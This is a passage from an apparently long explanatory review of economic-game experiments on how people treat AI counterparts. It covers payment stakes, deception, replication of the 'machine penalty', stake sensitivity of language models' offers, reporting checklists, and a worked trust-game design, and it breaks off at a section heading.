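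Dominance, the requirement that participants' own pay outweigh everything else, is awkward for research on generosity because every dictator would then keep all the money. Researchers who study social preferences therefore need a looser version, in which both players' earnings outweigh everything else. Even that version is hard to apply when participants don't know who receives a machine's earnings.

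### Gneezy's objections

Gneezy thinks economists should normally keep paying participants, but he objects to journals that reject every study without payment. One of his reasons is that small payments can do harm. He and Aldo Rustichini found that people did worse on IQ test questions when they received a small payment for performance than when they received none, while a larger payment worked better than a small one. People may take a small sum as a sign that the task is unimportant, or start to see a favour as a transaction. Someone who would have shared out of decency might decide that a choice over 10 pence isn't worth thinking about.

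Very large payments can also worsen performance, as Ariely and colleagues (2009) found on tasks that needed memory, creativity or motor skill. This is a small concern in a dictator game, which has no right answer, but a bigger one in a timed bargaining game.

Payment schemes can also confuse people. Danz and colleagues (2022) told participants the true odds of an event, then paid them to report those odds under a rule that rewards honesty. Explaining the rule raised the rate of false reports to over 40%, and participants were most truthful when the researchers left out the payment numbers. Paying participants to estimate how likely it is that their opponent was human could cause the same problem.

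The evidence that payment improves behaviour is mixed. Smith and Walker (1993) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that higher rewards brought choices closer to theory and made them less variable. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 and found that payment most commonly left average performance unchanged, although it often made performance less variable. Hertwig and Ortmann looked at 186 studies in one psychology journal. Only ten compared paid with unpaid participants, and five of those found no significant overall effect on performance.

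Gneezy suggests that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. If so, a low-stakes experiment can show that people treat machines worse than people, but not how much worse. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but higher stakes could still eliminate the penalty against machines or create one where none existed, since neither change reverses the direction of an effect.

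### What a choice is worth

The table shows what three recent experiments paid. The yen figures convert to pounds at roughly 200 yen to the pound.

| | Money at stake in a round | Rounds that counted | Average value of one point | Gap due to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godazgar and colleagues | at most £3.06 | 1 in 10 | at most 2.6p | 0.95 points in first offers, or 2.4p |
| Ferraz and Houf | 20p | all 30 | 0.2p | 6.7 points in price, or 1.3p |
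| Fu and colleagues | 4,000 yen (£20) | 1 in 10 | 4 yen (2p) | 3.5 points in opening offers, or 14 yen (7p) |

The gap in the second row is how much the price rose when the description named a human. In the other two rows, it is the difference between offers to a human and offers to an AI.

The fixed fee in the group bargaining game was about £6 an hour. Moving one point at the start of a round cost a player about 2.5 pence on average, or 15 seconds' pay at that rate. After a minute of bargaining, it cost half as much.

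The odds that a round is paid affect how much money a participant can expect to gain by thinking about a choice. Dominance concerns that gain, which supports using 2.6 pence per point rather than the full 25.5 pence that a point was worth in the paid round. One can argue for the full figure because a participant who treats each round as the one that counts, as Bardsley's design assumes, has the same best choice whatever the odds. But people don't always reason this way. Gneezy cites Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2015), who gave people identical risky choices under nine payment schemes and found substantially different tastes for risk.

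In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut had people play a public goods game in groups with a bot labelled either human or AI. Contributions under the two labels differed by only a few tokens. Participants earned £1 for every 1,500 tokens, so a gap of five tokens was worth a third of a penny. The similar contributions may mean that people treat humans and AI alike in groups, or that with so little money at stake, few people thought hard about who would benefit.

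In the auction run by Ferraz and Houf, only players with a positive final balance earned a bonus. If balances started at zero, a player deep in debt late in the session could bid freely, since further losses would not reduce their pay. In most pairs, at least one player finished without a profit, so this may have affected many people. Their bids in those rounds would show little about how they weigh money against beating a person or a machine.

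### What larger sums do when people play people

The best-known test of high stakes is an ultimatum game that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India and published in 2011. According to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), the 916 participants divided one of four sums, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum rose, proposers offered more money but a smaller share, and responders became less likely to refuse low offers.

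Refusing a 20% offer cost responders about 19 minutes' wages at the lowest stake and wages for eight 40-hour weeks at the highest. Gneezy compares their behaviour to the demand for any other good, in that people buy less fairness when its price goes up.

The proposers' behaviour is harder to interpret because the researchers wrote the instructions to encourage low offers, so that they would have enough of them to study refusals. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) also caution that the sample was fairly small. In their meta-analysis, they found no strong evidence that proposers offer a smaller share when stakes are high. Stakes seemed to matter slightly more in dictator games, but the difference between the games was not conclusive. An earlier meta-analysis of dictator games by Engel (2011), covering stakes from nothing to $130, found that larger sums made dictators give a very slightly smaller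 share.

Low stakes therefore seem to distort average offers between people only slightly. Online evidence supports this. For *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) recruited 756 people on Mechanical Turk to play four standard games, either with no money at stake or for at most $1. They concluded that results from the site were comparable to those from laboratories, even at such low stakes.

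Higher pay also seems to do little to correct mistakes. Enke and colleagues (2023) gave participants in a Nairobi laboratory reasoning problems for hypothetical pay, ordinary laboratory pay or more than a month's income. At the highest stakes, participants took 40% longer but did little or no better. One problem asked them to test a logical rule. At every pay level, about 20% answered correctly when the rule was about abstract cards and about 60% when it was about the drinking age in a bar.

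In studies with machines, some of the behaviour that researchers attribute to attitudes comes from mistakes. For example, participants who thought a computer was moving at random lost money by defecting, because it was actually copying their last move. If Enke and colleagues' result carries over, a clearer description of the program would help these people more than a larger prize.

### An experiment on payment and deception

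Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, varied payment and deception across six online studies with 1,843 participants. Some participants thought the other players were real. The rest knew the players were fictitious, and the researchers asked them to act as if the players were real. Participants' choices affected their pay in three of the studies but not in the other three.

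The researchers could estimate the effect of deception, but they could not separate the effect of payment from the effect of delay. When the payment rule changed between studies, so did, in almost every case, whether participants waited two weeks between a questionnaire and the games.

Deception made no significant difference to whether people shared in the dictator game, how much they shared, or whether they punished free-riders. That seems at odds with the finding by von Schenk and colleagues that generosity falls sharply when nobody receives the money. But Binder and colleagues asked people to pretend, and pretending to be generous cost little, since the stakes never exceeded $1.25 even though the games described sums such as $10.70. The evidence is also thin, as only 249 participants were deceived and the estimate is compatible with deception cutting the odds of sharing by almost three-quarters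 or raising them by 40%.

Only one measure changed. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer people would accept was lower by about 4% of the total sum among participants who thought the other player was real. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that participants refused fewer low offers from an AI when a person might lose out as a result. With seven measures, though, one significant result could easily be chance.

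### Would the machine penalty grow or shrink?

None of this evidence shows whether people treat machines differently at higher stakes. A direct test would pair real people with both a human and a machine counterpart at two or more stake sizes. No experiment described so far has that design, and published ones seem to be very rare, if any exist.

Theory doesn't settle whether the stakes are large enough. In the model that von Schenk and colleagues used, where β is the weight on the counterpart's earnings, multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the choice, because both sides of the comparison grow tenfold. The size of the stakes matters only if some part of the decision doesn't grow with the money.

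One such thing is a feeling with a fixed value, such as the satisfaction of having done something decent. Call its value f, and suppose that a participant who is ahead can give the counterpart an amount S at a cost of 0.4S. The participant shares if

βS + f ≥ (1 − β) × 0.4S

f can determine a participant's choice when the stakes are small but has little effect when they are large. The table shows calculations for two participants, using 10 pence for f and the weights that von Schenk and colleagues estimated towards a person (0.35) and towards a machine whose earnings go to a person (0.24).

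| | Giving £1 costs 40p | Giving £10 costs £4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cares less about the machine (0.24 against 0.35), and feels good about sharing with either | Shares with both | Shares only with the person |
| Cares equally about both (0.24), but feels good only about sharing with a person | Shares only with the person | Shares with neither |

With participants of the first type, a study would find no penalty at £1 and a large one at £10. With participants of the second type, the penalty would disappear as the stakes rose. Real groups probably contain both types.

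Larger sums also give participants more reason to choose carefully. Suppose that 30% of participants in a low-stakes study click at random, and that the rest share 15 percentage points less often with a partner labeled as a machine than with one labeled as a human. The measured gap is then 10.5 points. If higher pay cuts the proportion of random clickers to 10%, the gap rises to 13.5 points, although nobody's attitude to machines has changed.

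Carelessness could have the opposite effect and make participants less generous, if they react quickly to the word "AI". Someone with £100 at stake has more reason to ask what the program will do, or whether a person gets its money, and the answer might make them more generous. But participants in Nairobi who thought for longer rarely reached better answers, so researchers shouldn't assume that higher stakes will have this effect.

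Comparing studies reveals little about the effect of stakes. In the negotiation run by Fu and colleagues, players had about £20 to divide, and those who made the opening offer offered an AI 8% less than a person. In the group bargaining game, players had about £3 to divide and offered an "AI" 28% less. The penalty might be smaller in the first study because the stakes were higher. But one game had two players and the other three, and one study took place in a Japanese laboratory while the other was online in the United States. In the three-player game, a proposer could also make a deal without the AI.

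Cost is one reason for the lack of direct tests. Players in the group bargaining game earned an average bonus of about 80 pence, or roughly £1,800 for all 2,234 participants. At a hundred times the stakes, the bonuses would come to about £180,000. Testing whether stakes change the penalty also takes more participants. Compared with a study that only compares a person with a machine, a study split evenly into four groups needs about four times as many participants to detect that the penalty disappears at high stakes, and about sixteen times as many to detect that it halves.

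Economists have kept the cost of large stakes down by running experiments where wages are low, as Andersen and colleagues did. Doing the same in research on machines would add another source of variation because, as Godazgar and colleagues note, responses to artificial counterparts differ across countries.

Hypothetical stakes cost less than real ones, but evidence conflicts on how well they predict choices made for real stakes. Holt and Laury (2002) found that people became much more cautious as real prizes grew by a factor of up to 90, but hardly changed when the prizes were imaginary. Gneezy and colleagues (2025) found that, in another kind of gamble, large imaginary sums predicted high-stakes choices better than small real sums did.

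### Language models react to the stakes too

Raising the stakes may also change how the counterpart plays if it is a language model and the researchers tell it how much money is involved. A model receives nothing, so none of Smith's conditions applies to it, but the amount stated in its instructions still affects how it plays.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The table shows the estimated share each model offered at $10 and how that share changed each time the sum grew tenfold.

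| Model | Share offered at $10 | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 83% | −13 points |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 57% | −9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 41% | −5 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 15% | +6 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | no detectable change |

The models' offers also depended on how the other player was described. With the sum and the model's role held constant, DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a player described as human than to one described as an AI, while Gemma offered 24 points less. This design crosses the size of the stake with the identity of the counterpart, as a direct test of the machine penalty would need to, but it uses models in place of people.

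Polachek and colleagues gave the villagers' instructions to ten models, added a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees, and asked each model for 150 decisions in every condition. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily as the stake rose, and they were much lower than the villagers' offers. DeepSeek-R1 most often offered a single rupee. Most of the other models' offers rose and fell without a clear pattern. Half the models offered no more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, although the other player can refuse only in the ultimatum game. Most models also offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees, while the villagers' earlier earnings had made no significant difference.

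Even changing the units of the payoffs can affect the results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same number, with no consequence for anyone, changed one model's cooperation rate by up to 64 percentage points. The five models tested often shifted in opposite directions. Much of the change came from shrinking the payoffs to sizes that no human participant would tell apart.

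Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the numbers will become outdated, but the problem remains for anyone who pairs people with a live model and varies the stakes. If Llama 3.2 makes the offers and researchers raise the sum from $10 to $100, its average offer falls from 83% to 70%, by the estimates above. If participants then give the model less in return or refuse more often, the researchers may conclude that higher stakes make people harsher towards machines, when participants were responding to the model's lower offers.

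Researchers can avoid this by giving the model the same numbers at every stake. If they repeated Fu and colleagues' negotiation, for example, they could pay participants 400 yen a point instead of 40 while the model still bargained over the same 100 points. Participants might still assume that the AI had been told how much money was involved, so the instructions would need to say that it had not.

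## Do findings about how people treat machines replicate?

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its repeats of 100 published psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. A year later the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues published repeats of 18 laboratory experiments in economics, 11 of which (61%) replicated the original result.

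Neither project can show whether economists' rules on payment and deception explain the higher replication rate in economics, because nobody varied the rules while keeping the experiments the same. Replication rates also differ by topic. In the psychology project, about 50% of findings from cognitive psychology replicated, compared with about 25% from social psychology, a gap as wide as the one between economics and psychology. With only 18 experiments, the true rate in economics could be anywhere from about 36% to 83%.

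Later projects found higher replication rates than the 2015 project. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen (62%) replicated, though the effects across all 21 averaged about half their original size. Many Labs 2, also from 2018, repeated 28 psychology findings in large samples and confirmed about half.

No comparable project seems to exist for experiments with machines. The nearest substitutes are a large meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, and repeated tests of a few findings.

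### What 146 studies add up to

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results from 146 studies in which people dealt one-to-one with a machine or a person. It included only studies in which the two partners played the same role and performed equally well, though their voice and appearance could differ. Its averages are therefore fairly close to the effect of labelling a partner as a machine rather than a person.

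Studies measure behaviour on different scales, so Zhou and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with a machine − average with a person) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. J corrects for small samples and is 0.99 for a study of 116 people. If dictators give a person 3 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a g of −0.65 means they give a machine 1.3 units less, or 1.7. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

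| Response to the partner | Studies | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing it as able to act intentionally | 11 | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding it responsible | 12 | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
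| Behavioural trust | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People are clearly less generous to machines than to other people, but they trust machines about as much and play strategic games with them in much the same way. This fits the earlier distinction between concern and expectations, because the amount someone gives in a dictator game depends only on concern.

The line between the categories is not sharp, however. Zhou and colleagues counted adapting to a partner's point of view in a joint task as prosocial behaviour, along with sharing money. They drew up their categories after seeing what the studies had measured, though before calculating any averages. The near-zero average for strategic behaviour is unlikely to result from large effects in opposite directions cancelling out, because the strategic results varied only slightly more than chance would produce.

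March reached a similar conclusion from studies without deception, while Zhou and colleagues included studies that used pseudo-humans and Wizard-of-Oz designs. Because the two reviews agree, the penalty is less likely to come from one discipline's methods.

### Imagined and real encounters

In some of the 146 studies, participants read a description of an encounter, imagined being in it, and rated the machine or person described, without interacting with a partner.

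Studies that asked participants to imagine an encounter sometimes found differences between how people judge machines and how they judge other people that live studies did not. In imagined encounters, participants held machines much less responsible than people for what happened, but in real-time encounters the difference was not significant. Ratings of qualities such as rapport, empathy and attention to the customer's needs showed the same pattern.

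A likely reason is that someone who imagines a robot has little to go on except the idea of one, while someone who deals with a real robot can respond to what it does. In these studies, the robot behaved much like the human counterpart. A written scenario may also make it easier for participants to guess what the researchers are comparing. But among the studies of responsibility, every imagined encounter took place online and every real one in a laboratory, so Zhou and colleagues cannot say which difference mattered.

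Zhou and colleagues could not test whether imagined encounters exaggerate the gap in prosocial behaviour. They looked for explanations only when results varied more than chance would produce and at least ten studies were available, and prosocial behaviour met neither condition. Their test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, also required ten studies, so they did not run it for prosocial behaviour (nine studies) or moral engagement (eight). They searched only peer-reviewed work in English, so they would have missed unpublished null results.

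Zhou and colleagues also did not preregister the review, that is, publish their plan in advance. They searched the literature in February 2024 and found no study of generative AI that met their criteria, so the averages describe how people treated robots, scripts and older programs. They did not compare studies by who received the machine's earnings, which can greatly change generosity.

### What a study of 116 people can detect

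The median study in the review had about 116 participants, or about 58 per group if it split them evenly between a machine counterpart and a human one.

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

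where d is the true effect in standard deviations. Setting n to 58 gives a d of 0.52, so the typical study could reliably detect only a medium effect or a larger one.

| True effect | People needed per group | Chance that two groups of 58 detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | about 40 | 94% |
| 0.5 | about 60 | 77% |
| 0.2 | about 390 | 19% |
| 0.09 | about 1,900 | 8% |

An effect of 0.2 is roughly equal to a fall in cooperation from 50% to 40%, which many researchers would consider important. Four out of five studies of this size would fail to detect it.

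In a study with 58 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, about one such study in five will detect it, and every significant result in the expected direction will overstate it by at least 80%. When journals publish mainly significant results, replications will tend to find smaller effects, even if the original researchers did nothing wrong.

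Studies in which each person meets both partners need fewer participants, and some of the 146 studies used that design. Pooling studies also reduces random error, so the pooled estimates are much more precise than those from any single study, but it cannot correct for missing null results.

Some researchers have recently planned studies to detect small effects. Godazgar and colleagues set a target of 2,000 participants in advance for *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

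### Algorithm exploitation, from the United States to Japan

Karpus and colleagues found that people are more willing to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative person, and called this "algorithm exploitation."

The evidence is much stronger for the trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma or the similar game of chicken. In the trust game, the gap between how second players treated people and AIs was far too large to attribute to chance. In chicken, 69% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken were significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. A repeat of the prisoner's dilemma with the same group size, about 100 people, would pass a two-sided test only about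 half the time, even if the true gap were as large as the measured one.

Godazgar and colleagues predicted that players in their bargaining study would keep more points in two-player deals with an "AI" than with a "human". The difference was small (5.37 points against 5.26). It would have been significant on the one-sided test they had registered, but they used the stricter two-sided test and reported no clear support for the prediction.

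Karpus and colleagues checked their own result. After running four classic games, they repeated the trust game and chicken with a different description of the AI. They also invented a game called Reciprocity, in which participants knew for certain that their partner had been kind to them. They drew the same conclusion from all nine experiments.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Japan for the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with translated instructions and similar pay. They predicted in advance that Japanese participants would exploit the AI, though possibly less than Americans had.

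| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, second player in the trust game | 66% | 56% |
| United States, prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% |

Neither Japanese gap was significant, and the researchers describe the phenomenon as absent in Japan, but the data don't establish that. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese players cooperated with a person, and the confidence interval for cooperation with the AI runs from 39% to 71%, so a large penalty remains possible. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, at least in the trust game, where the difference was clearly significant (p = 0.006), unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

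Participants' reported guilt fit the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The researchers had made no prediction about these ratings and treat the comparison as exploratory.

The American figures in the table are the original ones from 2021, so the 2025 paper is a new test in Japan and adds no evidence that the American result would replicate.

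Independent teams have provided some supporting evidence. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues found a similar but much smaller gap when ChatGPT played for someone in the trust game. Wang, Song and colleagues found a closer match in China, reported in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026). They paired some of their 1,152 students with language model agents that almost always cooperated and kept their promises. These students cooperated about half a standard deviation less than students paired with people, even though the people were less reliable partners.

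### Are computers still social actors?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that the machines have no feelings. This theory, known as "computers are social actors", predicts that people will treat machines much as they treat one another, which suggests that there should be little or no machine penalty.

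One of the founding experiments, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, quizzed them and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated its performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. People tend to judge an interviewer's work more kindly when that interviewer asks, and participants seemed to do the same for the computer.

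Each of these groups had only ten people, so the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the study with 132 participants in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Ratings averaged 5.7 in both groups (d = −0.03). By rough calculation, this result rules out an effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations in the original direction, but not a smaller one.

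Heyselaar concludes that people's tendency to treat a technology socially fades as the technology becomes familiar. In the early 1990s few people had the internet at home, and a computer that seemed to converse was a novelty. By the same reasoning, people will eventually stop treating chatbots and robots socially too.

One failed repeat cannot establish that the effect has faded since 1994, because it may never have been as large as the 1994 study suggested, or may not have existed. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines. That would fit the averages, since both groups gave ratings as high as those of the polite group in 1994. The original study had a third group who answered on paper. A similar group in the repeat might have shown whether people gave politer answers on a computer than on paper, but Heyselaar left it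 out because answering on paper might change the ratings for other reasons.

Researchers still rely on the theory. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study of how people talk to language models, cites the failed replication but argues that the theory should hold for chatbots because they are still new and send richer social signals than a desktop computer. That claim still needs to be tested. The averages from Zhou and colleagues partly support the theory, since people adapted their behaviour equally to machines and to people (g = 0.00 across 22 studies) but were less generous to machines.

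### Experiments in which the penalty shrank or vanished

Besides the agents that always cooperated, Wang and colleagues tested selfish agents and agents they called fair, which gave their own interest slightly more weight than the common interest. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, changing partners every round and exchanging messages before each decision. Participants knew whether they faced people or "intelligent machines".

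| Type of machine | Cooperation compared with human partners, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Fair | 0.11 lower (not significant) |
| Cooperative | 0.52 lower |
| Selfish | 0.97 lower |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcome the machine penalty, but with 144 people per group, their result is also compatible with a remaining penalty of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

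The comparison also mixes the effect of the partner's label with the effect of its behaviour, because the fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than pairs of people did. Participants then broke their promises to the fair agents more often than they broke promises to people. The penalty may therefore have persisted in how often people kept their promises, while the agents' skill at reaching agreements offset it.

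In a second set of sessions, participants read only that they were interacting with "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results were the same. This suggests that the differences between the three kinds of agent came from what the agents said and did.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut also expected a penalty and registered that prediction before collecting data. In the public goods game they ran for *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, with three people and one bot in each group, average contributions under the two labels differed by less than half a token out of 100. They then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and concluded that the difference was below 5 tokens.

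That conclusion is less secure because the researchers chose the limit of 5 tokens after registering the study. They also analysed the 236 participants as if they were independent, although people in the same group reacted to one another's contributions. If contributions within groups had a correlation of about 0.45 or more, the added uncertainty would make the test fail. Forty-four participants (18.6%) doubted the description of their group. Excluding them increased the estimated gap to 3 tokens, which was still not significant.

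The game may also have been poorly suited to detecting how people respond to the bot. Participants saw only the group's total, and they contributed about the same whether the bot gave everything or nothing, so it is hardly surprising that the bot's label made no difference either. They also could not withhold tokens from the bot alone, because any token they kept reduced the other two people's earnings as much as the bot's.

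In the bargaining game, where the AI label did lower earnings, players made a separate offer to each opponent. Mutzner and Yasseri worked on both studies, so the difference in results probably comes more from the games than from the research team. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a human majority may also soften the penalty. They cite Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found a clear penalty in groups where participants believed all their partners were machines. The penalty disappeared only when players could both reward and punish one another.

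### When the counterpart itself changes

Repeating an experiment normally means giving new participants the same treatment. When the counterpart is a commercial language model, this may be impossible, because the company can update or withdraw the model.

Researchers in any country can reproduce the AI in the first experiments by Karpus and colleagues with a few numbers, because it cooperated with a fixed probability taken from how often people had cooperated. The agents that Wang and colleagues used ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Other researchers can reuse the instructions that made an agent "fair", but a different model may behave differently when given them. People cooperated most with agents that broke their promises occasionally, and less with those that never did or did so often, so a model that kept its promises slightly more or less often might produce a different result.

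Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by simulating games between agents that ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fair agents based on each model sometimes broke agreements, as the GPT-4 agents had. But the simulations included no people, so they cannot show whether people would cooperate with these models. Anthropic and Google had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by the time the paper appeared in April 2026.

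A change of model can make a sound finding look false. Suppose the label "AI" lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points and a model's friendly messages raise it by 10, so the original researchers find no net penalty. Years later, others repeat the study with a newer model whose messages raise cooperation by only 4 points, and they find a 6-point penalty. The label effect has replicated, at 10 points in both studies, but a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the first result was wrong or that people had turned against machines.

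Experiments without a working AI, such as the bargaining game, avoid this problem, but what participants imagine when they read "AI agent" will still change as new products appear.

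## What should a study of this kind do and report?

Existing guidance covers in detail how to document a language model. There is much less guidance on what to tell participants about the model, who should receive its earnings and how much money should be at stake.

### What the guidance covers

The most thorough reporting checklist is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in July 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. In 2025 they asked 68 experts to rate 29 possible items, which they cut and merged into 22. A panel of 80 voted on each, and the 14 items that more than two-thirds of the panel supported became the core list. The table shows the items that matter most for experiments with machine counterparts.

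| What researchers would report | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and exact version | 100% | Core item |
| The exact prompts | 98.8% | Core item |
| Settings, such as how random the replies are | 93.8% | Core item |
| Transcripts of conversations | 66.2% | Optional |
| Ethical implications, including deception and disclosure of AI | 56.2% | Optional |
| Who receives the model's earnings | No vote | Absent |
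| How much money is at stake | No vote | Absent |

The first draft of the checklist had a separate item on telling participants about the AI and debriefing them, and 77% of the experts who gave a view wanted it. Feuerriegel and colleagues then merged it into the broader ethics item, which didn't get enough votes. Several experts said they had voted against items that apply only to some studies or that ethics committees already check. Those reasons make sense for a list meant to cover every use of language models in research. But researchers could pass off a model as a person, leave its earnings unexplained and still complete all 14 core items.

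Journals fill part of the gap by requiring researchers to publish their instructions. The American Economic Association, for example, requires researchers to supply the instructions, programs and data for experimental papers. Instructions show readers what participants were told about the stakes and the payment rule. If they don't mention who gets the machine's money, readers learn that participants had to guess, but not what they guessed.

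*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) includes its participant instructions in full. Its 400 American participants played the first role in a trust game, with "a human" or "an AI agent" as the second player. They had 10 tokens worth a penny each and sent an average of 5.58 to a human and 4.89 to an AI, a gap of 0.7 pence. The instructions mention the second player's "final payment" but do not explain who collects it when that player is an AI.

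This affects how to interpret their main result. Participants sent humans and AIs the same amount when told that the second player wanted what was best for the participant, but sent AIs 1.4 tokens less than they sent humans when told that the second player wanted what was best for itself. Samson and Zaleskiewicz link this difference to a fear of AI with its own goals. Participants may also have reasoned that a selfish person, unlike an AI, would at least enjoy the money.

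Instructions can also distort what a task measures. In a trust game in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants read that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who took this literally would expect nothing back and send nothing, so the amount sent partly measures how much participants disregarded the instructions.

### Software that connects people and models

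Economists commonly run games with z-Tree, oTree, Empirica or LIONESS Lab, which handle rounds, roles and payoffs, according to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026). Newer tools add language models:

- *alter_ego* lets researchers put models into oTree experiments with people. Grossmann, Engel and Ockenfels introduced it in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (2025).
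- *botex* has a model take part in an oTree study by reading the same web pages as the human participants.
- Deliberate Lab runs live online studies that mix people and models. Qian and Tsai (2025), in *Deliberate Lab*, report that 88 experimenters used it with 9,195 participants over 12 months.

These tools can calculate what a model earned, but researchers still have to decide who gets the money and explain it.

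Simple Chat is a tool for adding chatbots to online studies. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* recommends that consent forms state clearly that participants will interact with a language model, and that researchers get explicit ethics approval if they hide this.

### A trust game designed from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether people trust a language model less than they trust a person, when a person gets the money either way. They could use a one-round trust game in which the first player and the second player (Player B) each start with £2, and the first player can send Player B money in multiples of 20 pence.

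First players decide before they see anything the other side does, so only the description of the other side can differ between the groups. Two groups, each told the truth about the other side, are therefore enough to measure the full label effect. However, the study can't measure how trust changes as people gain experience with a model.

#### The instructions

Everyone first reads the same text:

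> You have £2, and so does Player B, another participant. You can send Player B some, all or none of your money. We will triple what you send. Player B keeps the tripled money, except for any part that comes back to you.

They then take a quiz on the rules, which includes a question about who keeps the money. After the quiz, the software randomly assigns each person to one of two further messages:

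> Player B has already decided how much to send back for each amount you could send.

> X, an AI language model, has already decided how much to send back for each amount you could send. Player B had no say in this.

X stands for the model's real name. The two groups then differ only in who makes the decision. Naming the model, as Barak and Costa-Gomes did with ChatGPT and Claude, keeps participants from each imagining a different "AI". But the result then depends on that product's reputation at the time. The researchers also avoid words such as "partner", "opponent" and "trust", which hint at how people ought to play. This makes the text duller, so some participants may pay less attention.

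The sentence about Player B having no say keeps participants from thinking that Player B is hiding behind the model. This precaution may not matter much, since Dvorak and colleagues found that people were about as generous when the other person had chosen to hand a decision to ChatGPT as when the computer had assigned it to ChatGPT at random. The sentence also makes the study less like everyday life, where people usually choose to use AI.

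If the consent form warned everyone that they might face an AI, the first group might doubt that Player B had really decided. The researchers therefore name the AI only on the decision screen, where anyone can leave and keep their participation fee. They must report how many people leave each group, because unequal dropout would make the groups less comparable. An ethics committee might still insist on a general warning. First players never type anything to the model, so none of their words go to the company that runs it.

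#### Player B

The researchers recruit 800 people to be Player B before they recruit any first players. Half state how much they would return for each of the ten amounts a first player could send. The other half agree to let the model answer for them. Collecting the answers in advance spares people from waiting online for a partner and lets the researchers check the model's answers before they affect anyone's pay. However, people may choose differently when they answer ten hypothetical questions than when somebody has just sent them money.

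Each first player has a separate Player B, which is expensive. Naming one beneficiary for all 400 games with the model would save money, but that person would collect hundreds of pounds, and participants might see little reason to add to that. Having no beneficiary would save even more, but participants would have less reason to send the model anything. The design has no third group in which nobody gets the model's earnings, so it cannot measure how much having a beneficiary matters.

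#### The money

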